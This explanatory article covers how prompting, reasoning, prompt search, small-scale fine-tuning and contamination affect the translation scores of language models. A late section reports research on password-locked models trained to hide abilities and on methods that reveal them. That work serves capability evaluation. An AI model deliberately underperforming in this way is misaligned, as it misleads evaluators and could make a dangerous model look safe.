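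One author, a native speaker of Chinese, examined a few of the outputs. In a post about "threading" on a social network, the direct translation rendered the word as a computing term, while the staged version correctly referred to a thread of posts. But the research stage also flagged phrases that needed no special treatment, and one revision added a detail about touching a bruise that wasn't in the source. No independent raters judged the translations, and all the main scores come from one family of metrics.

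Asking for another attempt may work about as well as the four stages. Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025), in *Please Translate Again*, repeated the staged method with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also asked each model for a translation and then told it to translate the text again and make it better. For GPT-4o-mini, a single request to retranslate beat all four stages on every metric, both for single segments and for longer texts. Gemini did slightly better with the stages on longer texts, which Briakou and colleagues had designed them for.

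Wu and colleagues also found little benefit from the research stage. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the notes had influenced the translations, and it detected an influence about as often in those that got worse as in those that improved.

Further requests show how much the conclusion can depend on the metric. These are Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on single segments, averaged over eight languages. CometKiwi here is a larger version of the quality estimation model above, and XCOMET is a relative of COMET that also marks errors:

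| Attempt | COMET (higher is better) | CometKiwi (higher) | XCOMET (higher) | MetricX (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84.44 | 70.69 | 82.52 | 2.78 |
| Second | 84.32 | 70.99 | 83.67 | 2.33 |
| Third | 83.89 | 70.68 | 83.31 | 2.32 |
| Fourth | 83.46 | 70.37 | 82.96 | 2.33 |

By the fourth attempt, COMET has fallen by 0.98 points, while MetricX has improved by 0.45. Kocmi and colleagues found that a COMET difference of this size matches human judgement more than 90% of the time, but at least one of the two metrics must be wrong about these translations. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* found that repeated revision makes a model's translations steadily less literal, so the metrics may differ in how they score freer wording.

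The same paper asked models to write between two and five versions of each translation. Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, had an average error score of 3.50 for its first version, 3.35 for its second and 4.10 for its fifth. Qwen3-32B's score improved from 6.08 to 4.88. The models often stopped before the fifth version, so these averages cover different sets of texts and can't show whether the extra versions helped or harmed a given translation.

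None of this gives the model new facts. Gemini writes its research notes from memory, so the notes can list several senses of "threading" but can't supply a word Gemini never learned. The model needs reference material for that, such as the dictionary that helped GPT-4o with Manchu.

### Reasoning before the answer

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer. This has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. Users can often switch the reasoning off or limit its length, so it is easy to test whether reasoning also improves translation.

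Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, compared four models with reasoning on and off. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis* did the same with four others. Both used texts from WMT24++, an extended version of the 2024 test set, but they reached opposite results:

| Model | Metric | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
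|---|---|---|---|
| Command A Reasoning | XCOMET (higher is better) | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus | XCOMET | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | XCOMET | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | XCOMET | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 8.27 | 8.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | MetricX-24 | 6.65 | 6.25 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | MetricX-24 | 4.98 | 4.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MetricX-24 | 3.58 | 3.32 |

Reasoning lowered translation quality for all four models in the first study and raised it for all four in the second. The studies also differ in their models, metrics and languages, with nine languages in the first and 54 in the second. Most of the changes in quality are small. An improvement of 0.26 on MetricX corresponds to about a quarter of a minor error per segment.

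DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, and about two thirds of its loss comes from Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For Chinese alone, its score dropped from 79.3 to 70.4. A drop this uneven could come from a fault in the output, such as extra text, rather than worse translation, but it's impossible to tell from the scores.

To explain their result, Rajaee and colleagues examined the models' reasoning. In mathematics, a reasoning model tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. When translating, the models mostly split the text into pieces and translated them in order, without considering alternatives. The team counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often introduce a change of approach, and found an average of 1.56 per text for Command A and about 0.1 or fewer for the others. This measure is crude, but it is consistent with their finding that reasoning did improve translation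 after they trained a model on examples of drafting and revising.

The length of the reasoning seems to matter little. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models on literary, medical and other texts. General-purpose models typically improved slightly when the limit on reasoning rose from zero to about 100 tokens, but hardly improved further as it rose to 2,000. For Grok-3-Mini, switching from low to high reasoning effort changed the average score by −0.06 or +0.03 on a 100-point scale, depending on whether the language model judging the translations saw the reference translation.

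Li and colleagues also forced eight models to continue by inserting the word "wait" when they were about to stop, which lowered 55 of 64 scores. *PluraMath* (2026) likewise reports a weak negative correlation between reasoning length and chrF++. But length depended mostly on the model, so the correlation may show only that the models that reasoned at greater length were worse translators.

Reasoning was more useful for revision. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters clearly improved their own draft translations when they used 500 or 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but often failed to improve them without it. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, showed no steady gain, and the largest, with 32 billion, improved its drafts even without reasoning.

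The strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from *M-GATE* (2026), in which it improved translation in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.05 on a normalized scale. *M-GATE* used round-trip translation, where a model translates a text into another language and back. This is a useful test of whether information survived, but a stiff, literal translation can pass it easily. Evaluators can't assume that reasoning will help or harm a particular model, so it is safest to test the model with reasoning on and off.

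### Asking mT5 for one word at a time

Some procedures fail because they don't suit the way developers trained the model. Google trained mT5, a multilingual model, to fill gaps in text with a missing word or short phrase, so it never had to write a whole sentence. In *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners*, Patel, Li and colleagues (2022) gave mT5 two example translations and a gap where the third should go. The model often translated only the beginning of the sentence.

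Their solution was to keep the first word of the output, add it to the prompt in front of the gap, and ask again. For the sentence about the cat, mT5 might fill the gap with "The cat has". The program keeps "The" and discards the rest. The next prompt ends with "The" and a new gap, and the process continues until mT5 produces a stop marker. These are the BLEU scores, computed with a multilingual tokenizer, for the version with 3.7 billion parameters:

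| Procedure | English to Russian | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Ask repeatedly, keeping everything mT5 writes | 9.3 | 17.9 |
| Ask repeatedly, keeping only the first word | 20.1 | 26.9 |

The weights and the two examples stayed the same, so the first row understated mT5's ability by at least 18 points in one direction and 21 in the other. Keeping everything mT5 produced from each prompt worked less well because the words after the first were often poor. Across 182 language pairs, mT5 with this method and two examples matched the average score of versions of GPT-3 and XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, that were about twice its size and used 32 examples. The method is slower because the program has to prompt mT5 again for every word.

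### Where the model ends and the system begins

One could object that Patel and colleagues tested a program built around mT5 rather than mT5 itself. The same objection applies to the staged prompts and, even more strongly, to selection by COMETKiwi. How much of this counts as elicitation depends on which procedures the evaluator permits.

On a strict view, the model's ability is what it produces in a single response to a single prompt. Anything more is a system, and the score measures the whole system. The best argument for this view is that an outside component can account for much of the score. A program that writes random strings of words could be paired with a perfect judge that picks the correct translation whenever one turns up. Given enough strings, the pair would translate flawlessly, even though the program has no ability to translate. COMETKiwi is a much weaker judge, but it was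 trained on human ratings of translations. ChatGPT's scores rose very little when it judged its own candidates and rose clearly when COMETKiwi judged them, so part of that gain is due to COMETKiwi.

A permissive view counts any translation the model produces, unless the procedure used to get it contains the answer. Supporters can point out that every language model needs software to translate, because something has to run the model again for each token. The mT5 method does almost the same for words, so a rule that excludes it would be hard to apply consistently. A permissive test is also closer to how people work, since translators revise their drafts and are still considered able to translate.

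A compromise is to classify methods by where their information comes from. Briakou and colleagues distinguish methods that use only what the model learned in training from methods that also use outside resources, such as dictionaries, search engines or quality metrics. By this criterion, staged prompts, reasoning and the mT5 method all elicit the model's own ability, while selection by COMETKiwi creates a system. Selection by agreement also creates a system if agreement is measured with a trained metric such as COMET, but not if it is measured with a simple formula such as chrF++. But the criterion also classes human-written demonstrations as an outside resource, even though almost everyone treats few-shot prompting as an ordinary test of the model.

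The choice also affects comparisons between systems. Unbabel's Tower was the leading system at WMT 2024 by early automatic results. With all four stages, Gemini 1.5 Pro had slightly lower error scores than Tower in German and Chinese, and a clearly lower one in Japanese. Tower had used outside quality metrics and compute-intensive decoding to choose its output. The comparison therefore shows which procedure gave better translations, but not which underlying model is better at German.

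An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by reporting a score for each set of procedures. In the tests by Farinhas and colleagues, ChatGPT's greedy translations from English to Ukrainian scored 76.1 on BLEURT. No method that used ChatGPT alone did better, so the elicitation gap for that set is zero. Adding selection by COMET from 50 candidates raises the best score to 78.0 and the gap to 1.9 points.

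## How evaluators check whether a score is too low

Suppose a model scores 30 on chrF++ when it translates English into Icelandic with a zero-shot prompt. An evaluator who suspects the prompt lowered the score must search for a prompt that works better to find out how much the score could improve. The search needs rules, because anyone who tries enough prompts will eventually find one that scores higher by luck.

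### A search from start to finish

The evaluator first decides which procedures to permit and how many translations to generate. For Icelandic, the set *E* of permitted procedures might contain 30 combinations, made from six templates with 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations each, and the limit might be 10,000 translations. Fixing both in advance keeps the evaluator from stopping when the score happens to suit them.

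Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimate the score to expect on new data after running a prompt search with a given budget and using the prompt it returns. An evaluator can plot that score against the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tried, that budget was probably too small.

Before rewording a prompt, the evaluator reads about fifty outputs and runs two simple checks on all of them. One compares the length of each output with the length of its source sentence, and the other uses a program to identify the output's language. Outputs three times as long as their sources suggest overgeneration. If the target language is Icelandic, Danish outputs suggest that the model misread the request or has little ability in Icelandic. These checks come first because fixing the problems they reveal can raise a score more than any rewording.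 For example, cutting off surplus text raised one of BLOOM's scores from 3.4 to 30.2. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues more generally that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring and not from the model.

The evaluator next divides up the sentences. FLORES has 997 development sentences and 1,012 test sentences in each language. Arcan took demonstrations from the first group and scored translations of the second. To search for a better prompt, the evaluator needs a third group, because the prompt already contains the reference translation of each demonstration sentence. The evaluator could set aside 100 development sentences as demonstrations and compare prompts on the other 897.

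Evaluators have to vary the template and the number of examples together. With some of PaLM's templates, one example lowered the score and ten raised it, so an evaluator who tried only one example might have concluded that examples lower the score.

Running all 30 combinations on 897 sentences would take nearly 27,000 translations, which is over the budget. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) narrowed down roughly 175 instructions per task in stages. They tried every instruction on ten test items, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the rest. For Icelandic, the evaluator could run all 30 combinations on 100 sentences and the best five on the other 797, for a total of 6,985 translations.

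Finally, the evaluator runs the winning prompt and the original prompt once each on the 1,012 test sentences. The difference between the two scores estimates the elicitation gap. The whole check uses 9,009 translations. If the evaluator tries more prompts after seeing this result, the test sentences become development sentences, and the next final score needs new test sentences.

### Reporting more than the best prompt

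A model may score much lower with ordinary prompts than with the best one, so the evaluator should report the distribution of scores as well as the highest.

Small changes to a prompt's format can change a model's score a lot. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and changed only the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering of the prompts. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest they found was 76. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't remove the gap.

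Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. In 14% of cases where one Llama 2 model beat another by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in a different format. These models are old, but *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that harmless rewordings still affect the scores and rankings of recent models, including models that reason before they answer.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for different readers. Someone who is building a product around one fixed prompt wants the maximum, and someone who wants to know how robust the model is wants the average. For a mixture of the two, they multiply the maximum by one minus the distance between maximum and average:

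$$\text{CPS}=\text{Max}\cdot\big(1-(\text{Max}-\text{Avg})\big)$$

On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct had the highest maximum score, 0.74, but its average over all the instructions was 0.17, so its combined score is 0.32.

Testing a hundred templates in full costs a hundred times as much as testing one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, found a way to estimate the whole distribution for about the price of two ordinary runs. Their method gives each template *i* a quality *θᵢ* and each test item *j* a difficulty *βⱼ*, and assumes that

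$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

Evaluators test each template on only a few items, assigned so that every template and every item gets about the same number of trials. A program then estimates each template's quality and each item's difficulty, and uses these estimates to predict the missing results. With 100 templates and 1,012 sentences, doing as many translations as two full runs would mean testing each template on about 20 sentences.

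Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile of the estimated scores as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as what a user with no prompting experience might get. They developed the method for answers marked right or wrong, but it extends to scores within fixed limits, so it should work with COMET's sentence scores. BLEU fits less well because it pools its counts over the whole test set.

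The search also has to be equally thorough for every model in a comparison. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows how an uneven search distorts scores on multiple-choice questions. The model's answer is the option whose wording it assigns the highest probability, so an unfamiliar wording can lead to a wrong answer even when the model has learned the fact. Giving only the correct answers their most favourable wording raised a small model's accuracy by about 8 points, and doing this only for the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. The team therefore rewords every option and compares the best version of each.

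Evaluators comparing translation models need to put equal effort into each one. Equal effort could mean the same number of prompts, number of translations or amount of money. The results can differ depending on which measure the evaluator uses, so the report has to state it.

### When the best prompt is only the luckiest

The same prompt might score half a point higher or lower on a different thousand test sentences. Choosing the highest of many scores therefore favours prompts whose scores were raised by chance, just as choosing translations by a metric favours those that the metric overrates.

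Suppose 20 prompts are equally good and each BLEU score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.5 points. The highest of *K* such scores exceeds the true value by

$$\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

on average, where *κ_K* is the expected largest value among *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 prompts *κ* is about 1.87, so the best prompt will look about 0.9 BLEU better than it is. With five prompts the figure is about 0.6, and with 100 it is about 1.25. An evaluator who reported the winner's score would announce an elicitation gap of 0.9 where none exists.

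Real prompts differ in quality, so only part of the winner's lead over the average prompt is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for separating the two parts, in which the real share of the lead equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences in quality. Suppose the true qualities of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise is still 0.5. The winner will then lead the average by about 2.1 points, of which 1.7 are real and 0.4 are luck.

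Errors that the prompts share reduce the bias further. All 20 prompts translate the same sentences. If the sample contains many easy ones, every score goes up together, and this doesn't help any prompt to win. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts can do that. When the errors of any two prompts have a correlation *ρ*, the overstatement shrinks to

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_K.$$

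A correlation of 0.75 reduces the 0.9 points to about 0.5. An easy or hard sample may still make all the scores too high or too low, but the two errors are equally likely.

Scoring the winning prompt on a held-out set removes the bias. The prompt happened to suit the development sentences, and there is no reason to expect the same luck on sentences that played no part in choosing it. A held-out set is needed even though prompting doesn't change the model's weights. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the separation protects the estimate from the evaluator's choice of prompt, not from anything the model might learn.

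The held-out score has a small bias of its own, in the other direction. The search may have picked a prompt that is only second best, in which case the held-out score is too low as an estimate of the model's ability relative to *E*. If the search tries every procedure in *E*, the two scores lie on either side of the true value on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{held-out score of the winner}]\ \le\ A_E(M)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{best development score}]$$

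Evaluators often pick the second-best prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that even with 200 test items, the most frequent winner typically came first in no more than 60% of repeated tests. Prompts that keep changing places at the top usually have nearly the same quality, so picking the wrong one makes little difference. But the unstable ranking is a good reason not to claim that a particular wording is the best.

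The size of the bias depends on the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points for the top-ranked models on 14 public benchmarks, none of them for translation. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, the leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this bias. These figures are for choosing among models, but the arithmetic is the same for choosing among prompts. Halving the bias takes about four times as many test items.

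Luck could affect the instruction tests by Mizrahi and colleagues more, because they tested each instruction on only 100 items and some tasks had about 240 instructions. If all 240 had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 64%. Luck can't explain Falcon's maximum of 0.74 against an average of 0.17, but it could easily determine which of two models has the higher maximum. Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming the chosen prompt on new items.

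Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose a method for cases where new sentences are scarce, as they are for many languages. After the prompt search, the evaluator fixes a short list of prompts and takes a separate pool of sentences. A program repeatedly splits the pool in half, using one half to decide how much weight to give each prompt and the other to score the result. It then averages the scores. In the researchers' tests on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the method sometimes reversed the conclusion that a tuned prompt was better than the default one.

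A careful search for better prompts can still show that a score is too low. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six models from HELM, a public leaderboard that gives every model the same instruction. Software searched for better prompts using training and validation data kept separate from the leaderboard's test items. The models scored higher with these prompts than with HELM's, and the difference was statistically significant, so the leaderboard had understated their performance.

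### Training on a handful of sentences

An untried prompt might work even if many others have failed. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on a very small amount of data. A large gain in its score suggests that the model already had the ability to translate.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on sets of 16 to 74,623 sentence pairs. The 32-pair set covered ten directions, to and from English for Czech, German, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, with three or four pairs per direction. With those 32 pairs, the model matched or beat three instruction-tuned models of similar size, including the chat model that Meta had made from the same base. Going from 32 to 1,024 pairs added about 2 COMET points, and going on to the full set added only another 0.5.

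Three or four pairs are too few to teach a model Japanese. The test also included translation from English to Croatian, for which the 32 pairs had no example. Prompting would have made this model look worse, since it scored below the chat model with one or three examples in the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on two languages it had hardly seen, Icelandic and Hausa. Training on 512 pairs in each direction improved the scores only modestly. The model wrote in the right language, but the meaning was often far from the source. This makes the first result more convincing, because it shows that a small amount of training doesn't produce good translations in every language. For Llama 2, a low score in Icelandic mostly reflected a lack of ability.

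Evaluators can also limit what training teaches by limiting how many of the model's parameters it can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the difference between the untrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That is too little to store a vocabulary, but it could push the model towards using one it already has. The paper suggests this method as a possible way to tell whether training elicits an ability or teaches it. An evaluator could try it on a language such as Oro, where prompting scores leave open whether the model already knows the language.

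A higher score after training is evidence that the original score was too low only when there is little training data and the gain is large, because training can also add ability. For example, NLLB learned to translate Kalamang from about 1,200 sentence pairs.

A model can pick up habits from even a small training set. Zhu and colleagues replaced the German side of 1,024 English–German pairs with word-by-word translations and trained Llama 2 on them. When they then gave it a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying", it answered "The find I honestly said very annoying." Training on flawed text could lower scores after as few as 32 pairs. Training on 32 good pairs can presumably make the output resemble the references more closely. Since both the training and the test sentences came from WMT, some of the gain may come from matching WMT's conventions. Those conventions are unlikely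 to explain most of the gain, because the model also had to get the meaning right.

Fine-tuning can also hide an ability. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model only on translation into English, it did much worse at translating out of English and often repeated the source sentence. They concluded that the model was treating the task as writing English. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model in one direction shouldn't use it to judge the model's ability in the other direction.

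### Testing the checks on models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows a model's real ability in Icelandic, so it is hard to tell whether a check has found all of it. Researchers therefore build models that have a known ability but don't normally show it, and test which methods reveal it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) tested models trained to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on examples of one ability often unlocked others that the examples didn't cover, even ones hidden behind a different password. When there were no good examples but a program could grade the answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, often unlocked the hidden abilities.

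Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made models that were harder to unlock and compared more methods. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both the older type of model and the new one, but activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, prompting and steering failed on the new models, and only fine-tuning worked. Combining methods seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

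These results suggest that evaluators shouldn't rely too heavily on a failed search for prompts as evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the task requires a long answer, as translation and programming do. But neither study tested translation, and the results may not carry over. A developer deliberately trained these models to do badly, whereas an ordinary model that fails to translate has usually misread the prompt or doesn't know the language. Good examples were also available for the hidden tasks, but they aren't for many small languages.

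Tests on models trained to hide an ability can mislead. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if the hidden ability is very easy to bring out, success shows that the hiding was weak and proves little about the method. The training may instead have destroyed the ability, in which case even a perfect method would find nothing.

### When the score is too high

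Contamination causes the opposite error. If the test sentences or their translations were in the training data, the model can reproduce the reference from memory, and the score overstates its ability. A poor prompt can lower the same score that memorized sentences raise.

The overlap can be substantial, and it affected nearly a third of the references in PaLM's 2014 French-to-English test. Vilar and colleagues used the 2021 sets for German and Chinese partly to avoid this problem, and kept the 2014 French set mainly for comparison with earlier results. An evaluator can also remove the overlapping sentences and rescore the rest, although those may be easier or harder than the ones removed.

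In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Bloomz, a version of BLOOM with documented contamination. Its developers had included FLORES in its fine-tuning data. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of the 15 languages tested, including Tamil and Malayalam. When Tan and colleagues had it translate English sentences from two other collections into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia, its scores were close to zero.

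Bloomz's memorization was tied more to the target sentences than to any particular pair of languages. Bloomz had never been trained on Ewe or Maori, yet it scored above 10 BLEU when translating from them into a few of the memorized languages. Changing the source text didn't reliably prevent this. In one test, the team replaced the Vietnamese source sentences with new Vietnamese translations from the Portuguese. The new sentences shared little wording with the originals (31 BLEU), but Bloomz still scored 79 BLEU when translating them into Tamil.

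Tan and colleagues suggest testing for contamination by replacing the names in the source sentences. When they replaced every name, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU points, and Llama 3.1, which they used as an uncontaminated comparison, lost about 10. Llama was bound to lose some points because the references still contained the old names, so the size of the drop doesn't separate the two models very well. Searching the outputs for the old names might be more revealing. If the source now has "Lisbon" but a model still writes "Paris", it is reciting a memorized translation.

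A held-out set gives no protection if the model has memorized it too, which may happen with FLORES because both of its parts are public. Searching for prompts could make the problem worse, because the prompt that best triggers the memorized text will score highest. The safest remedy is to compute the final score on sentences published after the model's training ended. If only older sentences are available, a very high BLEU score is a warning sign of memorization. Good translations usually differ from the reference in many words, so an output can score 0.9 on COMET and only 40 on BLEU. A BLEU score of 80 is unlikely unless the model was trained on the reference.

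### What evaluators report

A full report for the Icelandic example would fit in a few lines. It might include scores of 30 chrF++ for the original prompt and 38 for the best of 30 combinations, both on the 1,012 test sentences. It would also include the median and range of the 30 development scores, the number of translations used (9,009), the share of outputs with extra text or in the wrong language, and any known overlap with the training data. Arcan similarly asks researchers to report how many languages a prompt requested at once and how often the model followed the required format.

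Few published scores come with this much information. Mizrahi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini didn't disclose the instructions used to produce their scores. One reason to keep instructions secret is to stop them from leaking into training data, but then nobody else can check whether the instructions suited the model.

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have a stronger reason to document their efforts, because a score that is too low could make a dangerous model look safe. In 2024, METR, one of these organisations, published separate guidelines on eliciting capabilities.
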